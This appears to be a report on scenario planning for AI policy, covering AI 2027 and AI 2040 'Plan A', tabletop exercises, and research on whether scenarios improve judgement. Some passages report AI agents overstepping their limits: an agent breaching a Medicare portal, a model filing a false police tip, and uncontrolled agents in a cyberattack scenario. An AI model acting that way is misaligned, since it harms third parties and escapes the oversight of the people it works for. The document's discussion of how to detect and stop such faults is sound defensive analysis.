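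A contingent action is something the agency prepares now but does only if a specific event happens. Switching off the agents is a contingent action, whereas buying the shutdown clause is a hedge. The agency should decide in advance what event would trigger the shutdown and who has the authority to order it, because officials may hesitate when thousands of applications are waiting. Staff should also practise handling applications without the agents. If they lose their skills, as the clerks did in the hospital's story, the agency can switch the agents off within a day and still be unable to issue a licence.

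## Examining one AI plan in detail

Windtunnelling compares several plans but gives each only one score per future. Scenario scrutiny tests one proposal more closely. The writer describes, step by step, a plausible future in which somebody carries out the proposal and it makes the world better. The AI Futures Project described the method in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, after publishing *AI 2027*.

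After each event, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already done what best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. If a government or company in the story passes up an obvious advantage, the writer has to explain why or change the story.

A proposal that survives this examination may still be bad. The AI Futures Project compares the story to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid. No sensible client would hire a firm that couldn't produce one, but a blueprint alone isn't enough to win the contract.

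### Where proposals break down

Trying to write a scenario shows that some proposals have little content. Few people would object to the democratic, multinational development of AGI, but nobody can write that scenario without knowing which countries take part and who decides what. An advocate who can't specify these details was mostly appealing to shared values.

Other proposals rely on a bad analogy. A government may plan to retrain people whose work AI takes over because workers displaced by earlier machines found new kinds of job. In a scenario where AI does all office work, these people might move into manual jobs, but there may be too few of those jobs, and automated researchers may soon build robots that can do them too. The AI Futures Project concludes that retraining is a bad proposal. That conclusion depends on how soon the robots arrive. If they took twenty years, retraining could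 still help many people for most of their careers.

The aim of beating China to AGI has a different fault. Its supporters often don't say what should happen after the United States wins. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom the AI Futures Project quotes, asks what the country would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China caught up. A government needs to choose among these options to know why it is racing.

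An international agreement on AI safety may depend on countries ignoring their own interests. If they were racing before they signed, they probably have reasons to cheat afterwards. Writers can look for other hopeful assumptions by asking what would happen if making AI safe were much harder than expected, or if the head of the leading company secretly wanted to be a dictator.

One reader of the post objected that leaders also act out of pride or on a whim, so nobody should assume that countries behave rationally. The AI Futures Project partly allows for this. It accepts that people misjudge their interests or fail to coordinate, as long as the story explains why. A president's wounded pride would count as an explanation.

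Writing a story can also show that a plan contradicts its author's own predictions. In the scenario that became *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. The writers then realised that neither country could easily check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme to the earlier part of the story to develop it, and also changed their real-world policy priorities.

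Finally, a proposal may not affect the main problem. The AI Futures Project imagines that a law making AI developers liable for harm is in force when OpenBrain, in *AI 2027*, must decide whether to slow down. The law might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it does little to resolve this choice.

A supporter of the law could reply that it is meant for a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI, or that it is only one part of a larger package. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies, but asks how much the supporter has to change the main story before the law makes a difference. The question is useful, but the example favours the group's own views because it tests the law in a future where racing companies and disobedient AI are the main dangers. Someone who expects a different future would get a different result.

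The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writing a plan as a story has drawbacks. A story doesn't show which parts the writer is sure of, and adding probabilities makes for awkward sentences, such as "with 38% probability, the United States nationalises AGI". Readers may get stuck arguing over details that don't matter. A busy official can take in a list of principles much faster than a long story. Writers may also grow more confident while still being confused about the parts they skipped. Perhaps the biggest risk is becoming attached to one future, so the group recommends writing others and preferring policies that work in many of them.

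### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a scenario it had spent about a year writing. *AI 2040* recommends a course of action rather than predicting what will happen. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the plan, the American president proposes a joint system for regulating AI. China agrees because it also fears losing control of AI, and because it is behind and would prefer a tie. Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat.

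They begin with the chips. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can follow each new chip to a licensed data centre. Sales records and data centres' huge power use help them find about 98.5% of existing chips. Each country can then inspect the other's data centres using monitoring equipment, which Alexander estimates would take one or two years to get ready.

Companies must publish their training methods, but they keep the finished models secret. In the early 2030s the two governments let AI become more capable at an agreed pace. In the middle of the decade they pause its development when it is about as capable as the most brilliant people, and put millions or billions of these AIs to work on alignment inside guarded data centres. By then, only 8% of Americans have paid work, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and the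 government pays every citizen a dividend. Around 2040, once people are sure the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs final control over things like nuclear weapons.

The planners expect the deal to fail eventually, so they don't simply stop AI for fifty years. Arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. A secret project might also be able to build superintelligence in a little more than a decade using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss. As chips and methods improve, a dangerous AI may need so little hardware that nobody could find it.

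The most unusual part of the plan prepares for the agreement's collapse, when both countries would have far more computing power than before and could start racing again. The plan therefore puts America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centres there, so each would have a reason to destroy its own before the other could take them.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if this safeguard failed, the race would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had signed a deal. How much this matters depends on how likely one thinks extinction is without the plan. At 99%, a faster race can hardly make things worse, but at 10%, the plan could raise the risk a great deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how the countries would watch and threaten each other, but includes very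 little about how they would make decisions together. For example, American officials might think a new model is safe enough to release while Chinese officials do not.

A more basic weakness is that the writers did not apply their own test to the United States. In the story, China and other countries follow their interests, even when this undermines the plan, but America makes only wise decisions. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies, yet the story does not explore how they might block the plan. One reader of the announcement asked why an American government that feared these companies wouldn't take them over.

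The exemption is needed because a story about what a country should do has to show that country doing it. But it leaves out a likely cause of failure. The group's own *AI 2040 transparency plan* names poor decisions by governments and companies as the greatest current worry.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, gives a 95% chance of a great future if the world follows Plan A well for ten years, 50% with a cruder slowdown that only limits computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. It also gives a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken in its first ten years. The 95% therefore applies only to futures in which the deal survives, and a government deciding whether to sign would need a figure that includes the chance that the deal fails.

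### Letting other people play the rivals

In a tabletop exercise, each participant plays one actor and tries to get what that actor wants, whereas a writer who controls every character can easily make a rival cooperate. An umpire or facilitator presents a crisis, the players decide what to do, and the umpire determines the results and starts the next turn. At the end they discuss what happened and what they would do differently. The AI Futures Project finds these exercises useful because the players look after their own interests, which keeps the story roughly in equilibrium.

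In *Intelligence Rising*, an exercise about a race to build very advanced AI, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Every turn, each team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort. Teams commit to their choices before seeing the others' choices, and they can keep some actions secret. The facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences, with 20 to 60 people each. The others had 4 to 20 players, usually 8 to 12. In most games, companies told governments that safety mattered while often neglecting it internally. Spies stole AI models or research secrets, and sometimes the victims didn't find out until late in the game. Countries that were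 losing the race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate, and pausing before AGI often helped.

RAND's exercises are shorter and involve no opposing teams. RAND developed its "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation and, according to *Strategic Information Warfare*, used it six times in 1995 for an imagined conflict with Iran. In the AI version, 10 to 16 people spend two hours advising the US president, usually as senior members of the National Security Council. They discuss a crisis, learn of a new development, and discuss it again. The facilitator then asks them to reconsider their first response. A notetaker records the whole discussion. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios by autumn 2025, and *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

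*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions with 50 participants, including 17 current or former government officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that no one controls. Participants wanted to prepare for a wider war if China was responsible, but they needed China's help to shut down networks if AI agents were. Because these responses conflicted, they looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting power and water systems.

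*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions. In the scenario, China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and then an American company says it already has AGI and asks for government support. Participants who worried most about China wanted to speed up American AI, while those who worried most about safety wanted an understanding with China. Both groups first had to judge whether the technical claims were true.

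*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials per session. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model that the government had funded. The officials spent time debating whether this counted as a national crisis, because nobody had set a threshold in advance. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks.

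Participants in both the American and European exercises struggled to check what AI developers told them, although the crises were quite different. That makes the finding more convincing than one from a single scenario, even though RAND designed all the exercises.

### What a game cannot show

As with plan B's simulated failures, the share of games that end in war is not the chance of a real war, because the designers choose the starting conditions and the umpire decides which actions succeed. In *Intelligence Rising*, the designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, to surprise the players. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game than to their expectations, as much by luck as by foresight. They also built the game around large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, so the start-ups that went on to lead the field had only a small role.

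A game can't show how people would behave if its players know little about them. The players in *Intelligence Rising* came mostly from Europe and North America. They portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, but this is evidence only of how they saw China. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Real leaders would also have more than a few minutes to decide, and far more to lose.

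The records can be weak too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had written reports for only 17 of their 43 games. For the rest, they relied on the memories of three facilitators, who had also helped design the game and who wrote the paper.

Like written scenarios, exercises are a poor way to choose between dangers, because people tend to ask for protection against the crisis in front of them. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 participants in ten sessions faced a pandemic caused by a virus that AI had helped create, and their highest priority was better monitoring for biological threats. Participants who faced a cyberattack asked for better analysis of cyberattacks.

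### Five assumptions in a deployment plan

The licensing agency can apply scenario scrutiny to plan B with the shutdown clause. Under this plan, AI agents from two suppliers draft the decisions, an official approves each one, and trained staff can take over if the agency switches the agents off.

In the scenario where the plan succeeds, the agents start in one office in 2027 and reach the others by 2029. Applicants get their licences in one week instead of six, and the savings cover the fees. For this to happen, five assumptions must hold until the end of 2030.

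| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Access | Both suppliers go on offering their agents |
| Reliability | The agents do the work the agency gives them and nothing else |
| Detection | Somebody notices a serious fault soon after it begins |
| Permission | The law lets agents draft every kind of decision |
| Price | The fees stay below the savings |

The agency doesn't have to invent every difficulty, because several occurred in 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

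If one of the agency's own agents had done this, the official who approves decisions would probably have missed it, because breaking into another organisation's website is not a licensing decision. The agency could not have used the shutdown clause until somebody told it about the break-in. A supplier that expects bad publicity has a reason to delay, so the story is not in equilibrium if the supplier reports every fault at once. The agency could require a report within, say, three days and charge a penalty for lateness. It should also limit its agents to a short list of websites and keep its own record of what they do.

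The agency could also be the victim. Its plan covers only the agents it hires, but anyone's agent can reach its application website. The agency needs to watch for break-ins there whether or not it signs the contracts.

In the second case, in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam, so it did little damage, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Anthropic knows its own models better than any customer does, so the agency has little reason to expect to notice such a fault sooner.

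This weakens the shutdown clause, which limits only the time between noticing a fault and stopping it. Suppose a fault spoils two applications every working day. If staff notice it on the first day and switch off the agents the next, it spoils about four. If nobody notices for two months, it spoils more than 80. With a saving of £25m in Take-Off, the clause was worth buying if the chance of Take-Off was above one in six. If slow detection cut that saving to £10m, the chance would have to be above one in three.

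The agency could improve detection by raising an alarm whenever an agent tries to do something outside its normal work. It could also plant a few faulty decisions each month and measure how long officials take to find them. If officials approve most of the faulty decisions, their approval offers little protection.

The third case shows that a company can lose permission to operate after a few alarming mistakes, even if its average safety record is good. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo, a robotaxi company, from running its driverless cars on the state's freeways. Several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. By its own analysis, its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says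 its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

The ban was also partial. Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. The agency has planned to switch off everything or nothing, but a court might forbid agents to draft refusals while still allowing them to draft approvals. The agency should therefore be able to switch off one task at a time. The trained staff would help under such a ban if there were enough of them to handle all the refusals, but a second supplier would not, because the ban would cover both suppliers.

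Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, not just in California. The agency could likewise lose access to part of a service because of a foreign regulator's decision, even if British law had not changed. Its contracts should specify how much notice a supplier must give and who pays for the extra staff.

None of these events tests the price, so the agency has to work out for itself how it might change. By 2029 the agency has moved many of its clerks to other work, and both suppliers know it would struggle without agents, so each has a reason to raise its fee when the contract comes up for renewal. Competition between the two would limit the increase, unless moving all the work to one of them would take a year. The agency should agree the renewal price before it signs, when its bargaining position is strongest.

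Three incidents show that an assumption can fail, but not how often it will. They became news because they were unusual, and a car on a freeway is not much like software that drafts a licence. Still, most of the remedies for this plan are cheap, and several would be worthwhile even if such failures were rare.

### How often a test has changed a plan

There appear to be no published cases of a government or AI company changing a plan because of scenario scrutiny or a tabletop exercise about AI. The one documented change is the AI Futures Project's own decision to prioritize verification technology. The group is a nonprofit with no governing authority, and it does not build AI.

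Officials have paid attention to AI scenarios. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In spring 2025, the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet co-hosted a full day of scenarios with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios. RAND's reports list the capabilities and emergency plans that participants in its exercises wanted, but these lists don't show that anyone changed a plan afterwards.

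Some changes may be secret, since governments rarely publish their crisis plans and companies rarely explain how they make decisions. Four of the *Intelligence Rising* games were for AI companies, and any of those companies could have changed something without announcing it. The changes that became public in 2026 followed real events. For instance, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. A ministry could check whether an exercise had made any difference by writing down its plan beforehand and reviewing a year later what it had changed and why.

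## Does scenario planning improve judgement and decisions?

Researchers have seldom tested whether scenario planning works, even though 38% of Fortune 1000 companies, the largest American firms, reported using it by 1981. A literature search in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgement, all of them conducted with students.

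Most other evidence consists of success stories. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, for instance, describes how a scenario about a deregulated, global market convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. Nobody knows what UPS would have done without the scenario. Researchers can better estimate the effect of scenarios by giving them to some people and not to others, or at least by questioning the same people before and after they use them.

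### Confidence

Managers often give ranges that are too narrow. When they are 90% sure that profit margins will fall within certain ranges, about one margin in ten should fall outside them, but usually many more do.

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker tested whether scenarios reduce this overconfidence. MBA students chose a strategic issue and gave ranges for quantities such as profit margin or market share. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges, showing less confidence in their forecasts. But the study had no control group, and people who have spent hours on a question may widen their ranges without any scenarios.

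Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did use a control group and found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates forecast things like world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because only one study had a control group, or because the MBA students knew more about their subject.

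Phadnis and colleagues then ran day-long workshops at three American transport agencies, where company executives, government planners and academics assessed real investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The researchers assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios. In the morning the experts discussed their own scenario, and in the afternoon they saw how each investment had fared in every scenario. Before the workshop, after the morning session and at the end, they said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were.

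The experts' average confidence barely changed. At an ocean port, where 15 investments were under discussion, it was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after, even though 70% of the individual judgements had changed. At a state transport department, 46% of the judgements were "highly certain" both before and after, even though the share supporting the investments fell from 80% to 73%.

These workshops had no control group either, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. A judgement could count as "changed" if it moved one step on a confidence scale, and some people would have moved that far just by answering the same question again a few days later.

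### Choices

The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, the experts chose among four strategies, from building specific projects (the least flexible) to setting money aside for that type (the most flexible). They chose specific projects 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards. The share of choices going to the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%. This is a substantial shift, but the 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, who were told in the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible.

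*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) directly compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty, using a decision tool that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often. Whether that is an improvement depends on the forecast's accuracy. If the forecast is accurate, a manager who picks a robust strategy may give up part of the catch to guard against conditions that never occur.

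Scenario planning may also reduce framing bias, the tendency to judge the same facts differently depending on how they are worded. For example, many people judge a licensing system more favourably when told it gets 90% of cases right than when told it gets 10% wrong. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that scenario planning reduced this bias in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. It also had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools, but Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated their own decisions. People who enjoyed an unfamiliar exercise may well rate their decision highly even if it is poor.

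Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a multi-round business game in which players had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Players who had imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when a player had done very well with the old strategy. This is better evidence than a self-rating because the game had a right answer. But Healey and Hodgkinson designed the game to reward switching, and the same exercise might have made players worse off if the old strategy had kept working.

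### When every outcome seems likelier

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a serious side effect of scenario exercises. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he spent about twenty years collecting and scoring forecasts by political experts. He also had some of the experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy.

Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome will occur. Afterwards, according to Econlib (2006), the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had imagined Quebec leaving, the Atlantic provinces staying with Ontario and Alberta moving closer to the United States. Each path seemed more likely once they had imagined it, in line with the simulation heuristic, but they didn't lower their other estimates to compensate. They also raised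 their probabilities for events that never happened.

According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was stronger for scenarios about change than for those about the status quo, and it grew as scenarios became more detailed. Specialists were more prone to it than educated people from other fields. It was also stronger among "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas and criticise their own, than among "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory.

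Foxes are usually the better forecasters, partly because they learn more from their mistakes. When a forecast failed, they changed their views by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, while hedgehogs changed theirs by 19%. The same openness hurt foxes in the scenario exercises because they were responding to stories instead of evidence.

Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% doesn't restore the expert's original judgement. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert gives an 80% chance that Canada stays together, 12% that only Quebec leaves and 8% that the whole country breaks up. After the exercise the figures are 70%, 50% and 38%, which total 158%. Dividing each by 1.58 gives about 44%, 32% and 24%. These total 100%, but the chance that Canada stays together has almost halved, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. When Tetlock pointed out the error,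 hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise.

Probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens later. The evidence that scenarios also made forecasts less accurate is weaker, and LeCompte calls it limited. Canada stayed together, so any method that raised the estimated chance of a break-up would score badly. A fair test would also include cases in which a dramatic change did occur, because the same exercise might have improved those forecasts.

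Phadnis and colleagues may have found a milder version of this effect at the port. After the morning session, each expert had studied only one scenario, assigned at random, so the assignment was no evidence of which future was likely. Yet when experts changed their judgement of an investment that looked useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. For investments that looked wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% of all changes.

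Some experts may have learned something lasting about an investment, such as a weakness that would matter in many futures, while others may just have given too much weight to the future they had spent the morning discussing. The study can't separate these effects. It also used the experts' own group votes to decide which investments were useful, so persuasive colleagues could have produced some of the change.

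### How one exercise can help and harm

If the basic effect of scenarios is to raise the probability people give to whatever they imagine, most of the apparent conflict between these findings disappears. Schoemaker similarly proposed that scenarios work by using one set of biases, including the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence.

Whether a scenario exercise improves someone's judgement depends on their initial estimate. Suppose a supplier has a 10% chance of failing, and the exercise raises each manager's estimate by 12 percentage points. A manager who had never considered the failure, and so in effect gave it a 0% chance, now estimates 12% and is much better prepared. A colleague who had already estimated 10% now estimates 22% and may spend too much on protection.

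Training can apparently keep most of the benefit without the harm. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to different kinds of training and teamwork in a contest to predict world events. Some received about 45 minutes of scenario training, which taught them to imagine more possibilities but warned them against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that total more than 100%. Others were trained in probability, which included looking up how often similar events had happened before, and the rest received no training.

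The researchers measured accuracy with Brier scores, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Scenario training and probability training both improved accuracy slightly, and probability training helped more. Among people working alone, forecasts in a question's first week scored 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Someone who always gave 53% to the outcome that happened would score about 0.44, and someone who always gave it 55% would score about 0.41. But in the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams (0.24 against 0.22).

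The result doesn't contradict Tetlock, who was on the research team, because the training included a warning about the error he had found. It shows that people can practise imagining alternatives without becoming worse forecasters. But most questions closed within months, and the forecasters could update their answers as news came in, which people planning a port for 2045 cannot do.

### Company performance

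Phadnis and colleagues found one field study of scenario planning's effect on company performance. The study, by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001), linked scenario planning to faster growth, higher profitability and a higher return on capital. Phadnis and colleagues point out that this may be because stronger firms are more likely to take up scenario planning.

An invented example shows how such a comparison can mislead. In it, 100 well-run firms earn a 12% return and 100 badly run firms earn 6%. Scenario planning has no effect on anyone's return, but 60 of the well-run firms use it and only 20 of the others do. The 80 users then earn 10.5% on average and the 120 non-users earn 8%. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly credit scenario planning with the difference of 2.5 percentage points.

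Researchers can adjust for measurable differences between firms, such as size or industry. In the surveys up to 1981, firms with longer planning horizons were more likely to use scenarios, so a comparison should at least adjust for planning horizon. Managers' willingness to change is much harder to measure. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and argues that interviews beforehand can help show whether an organisation will be receptive. Some managers defend a failing strategy, put off hard choices or pass them to somebody else. A firm without those habits might do better than its rivals even without using scenarios.

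Published cases also distort the evidence, because consultants and companies have little reason to publicise failures. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* criticises the literature for being full of apparent successes and calls for careful study of cases where the method failed.

Even a detailed case study can leave it unclear whether scenario planning caused a later change. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes González and Heracleous's study of NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 the centre's director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and planners produced three scenarios that took account of commercial spaceflight. Leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic and rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006. Yet the centre later formed partnerships with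 industry and took on much of the role one scenario had described. The scenarios may have prepared people for this change, but private companies were becoming more capable throughout those years, and the centre might have turned to them anyway.

Laws that require scenario planning could give researchers a fairer comparison. If a law applied only to companies above a certain size, researchers could compare companies just above the threshold with similar ones just below it. But such a study might mostly measure the effect of paperwork. Chermack and colleagues describe research by Wade and others on climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies. Many treated the exercise as "box-ticking", and only some could point to a definite change in investments, business models or risk management.

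### AI decisions

None of these experiments asked officials or executives to make a decision about AI, and the results may not carry over unchanged. The inflation Tetlock found was strongest when open-minded specialists imagined detailed stories of change, as they would in a workshop on superintelligence. But people who have ignored AI may start with estimates that are much too low, in which case the same inflation could make their estimates more accurate. Strong opinions could also limit the effect. At the port, experts who began certain of a judgement changed it after one scenario only 37% of the time, compared with 71% for all judgements.

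*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested whether different instructions help language models to forecast. One instruction was to step back and analyse hypothetical scenarios. Another combined scenario analysis with a "premortem", in which the forecaster assumes that a forecast has failed and explains why. Neither made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the result is weak evidence of how people respond to scenarios that a model has written for them. Chermack and colleagues report that several papers on AI did not get through selection for their journal's 2026 special issue on scenario planning.

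A useful experiment would not be hard to run. A government could randomly divide a few hundred officials into three groups and ask them to revise the same plan for using AI agents. One group would first read a single vivid story such as *AI 2027*, another a set of contrasting scenarios, and the third an ordinary briefing of the same length. Reviewers would judge the revised plans without knowing which group had written them. The officials would also forecast AI developments due within a year, and researchers would score their accuracy. A second round of questions six months later would show whether any effect had lasted.

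### Rules for running an exercise

An organisation can guard against inflated probabilities by asking each participant to estimate the probability of each outcome before reading any scenario, and again after studying the whole set. Participants should answer privately both times so that nobody copies a senior colleague. The outcomes must not overlap, and the list needs an entry for "none of these", or the probabilities may not add up to 100%.

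Here are invented averages for the licensing agency, whose officials judge which of the five British scenarios the world of 2030 will most resemble.

| Outcome | Before | After | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Open Frontier | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Augmented Growth | 25% | 25% | 18% |
| Transformation Economy | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Take-Off | 10% | 25% | 18% |
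| None of these | 15% | 20% | 14% |
| Total | 100% | 140% | 100% |

The agency's shutdown clause was worth buying if the chance of Take-Off was above one in six (about 17%), assuming the clause would also be wasted if none of the scenarios occurred. The officials would have rejected the clause before the exercise and bought it afterwards, even with their probabilities scaled to add up to 100%.

They should therefore ask each other what they learned about Take-Off. Evidence that AI was already doing most of a leading developer's research could justify a higher estimate. If they can't name a new fact or argument, it is safer to go back to 10%.

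Asking for probabilities that depend on the decision also helps. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because they can't tell from a bare 20% chance of some event whether a particular action would change that chance. The agency could ask how likely a month-long breakdown is if it hires one supplier and if it hires two.

Finally, when the agency compares its plan before and after the exercise, it should note which scenario prompted each change. Some changes would have happened anyway, so an agency with several offices can give half of them the scenarios and have the other half spend the same day discussing the plan without scenarios. If both groups propose the same changes, the agency can skip the scenarios next time and keep the day of discussion.

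## Attaching probabilities and dates to scenarios

The hospital group wants to know when an AI agent will first be able to run its referral service for a month unaided. If one of its scenarios puts this in 2028 and another in 2036, the board may conclude that it will happen between those years. Whether the scenarios justify that conclusion depends on what "bounding" a date means.

### What a bound can mean

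The strictest bound is a limit that the date cannot pass. If the agent needed a data centre that takes two years to build, it could not arrive sooner. Such a limit comes from knowledge of construction and hardware, and it holds only while the agent needs the data centre, which a better algorithm might make unnecessary. Planners cannot establish a limit by writing several scenarios, because events may follow none of them. Adding "any other date" to the set would cover every possibility, but the set would then rule nothing out.

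A weaker bound is an interval with a stated probability, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel of experts about AGI, which it defined as AI on sale to customers that beats a top-tenth professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they did, the median expert gave a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

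Half the probability therefore lies between 2039 and 2065, but only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 80% removes that condition and leaves about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Anyone who reads the panel's headline date of 2050 as an even chance is therefore too early by some years. (The calculation is rough, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.)

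A forecast interval is hard to use unless the forecaster states its confidence level. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) compares dates published by various researchers. Its author had to guess how to convert many of them into 80% intervals because the researchers had used different confidence levels. One forecaster's range may be narrower than another's only because it is a 50% interval and the other is a 90% interval.

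Planners can choose a range of dates to prepare for without assigning it a probability. A hospital board, for example, might set its range by considering the consequences of being wrong. It might prepare for a technology to arrive at any time from 2028 to 2036, because an early arrival would find the hospital without safeguards, while preparations for later dates can wait. A set of scenarios can provide this kind of range by itself, but it can provide an interval with a stated probability only if someone assigns probabilities to the scenarios. Planners have argued for decades about whether to do so.

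### Whether to publish the odds

The Government Office for Science did not estimate the likelihood of its 2030 scenarios, arguing that neither more data nor probability calculations can resolve deep uncertainty. Leaving out probabilities also keeps readers from dismissing unlikely scenarios. A minister who reads that the Take-Off scenario has a 5% chance, for example, might skip it, even though it would do the most damage.

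Yet some of the office's findings bear on how likely its scenarios are. For example, it expects a few companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI. That seems to make Open Frontier, where models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, less likely, though a reader can't tell by how much. New data can also shift the odds, even if they don't remove deep uncertainty. The office rewrote its own scenarios because AI had advanced so far between 2023 and 2026.

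Climate scientists had the same dispute in 2001. A year earlier, the UN's climate panel had published 40 emissions scenarios without saying which were more likely. Climate models using these scenarios projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers could not judge how serious the danger was without knowing how likely the high temperatures were. He argued that if experts would not estimate the probabilities, policymakers would have to do it themselves.

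Temperatures in the middle of the range would be more likely than 5.8°C even if all emissions paths were equally likely and so were all estimates of how strongly the climate responds. Only high emissions and a sensitive climate together lead to 5.8°C, while many combinations lead to something in the middle. In the same way, two fair dice total seven six times as often as twelve.

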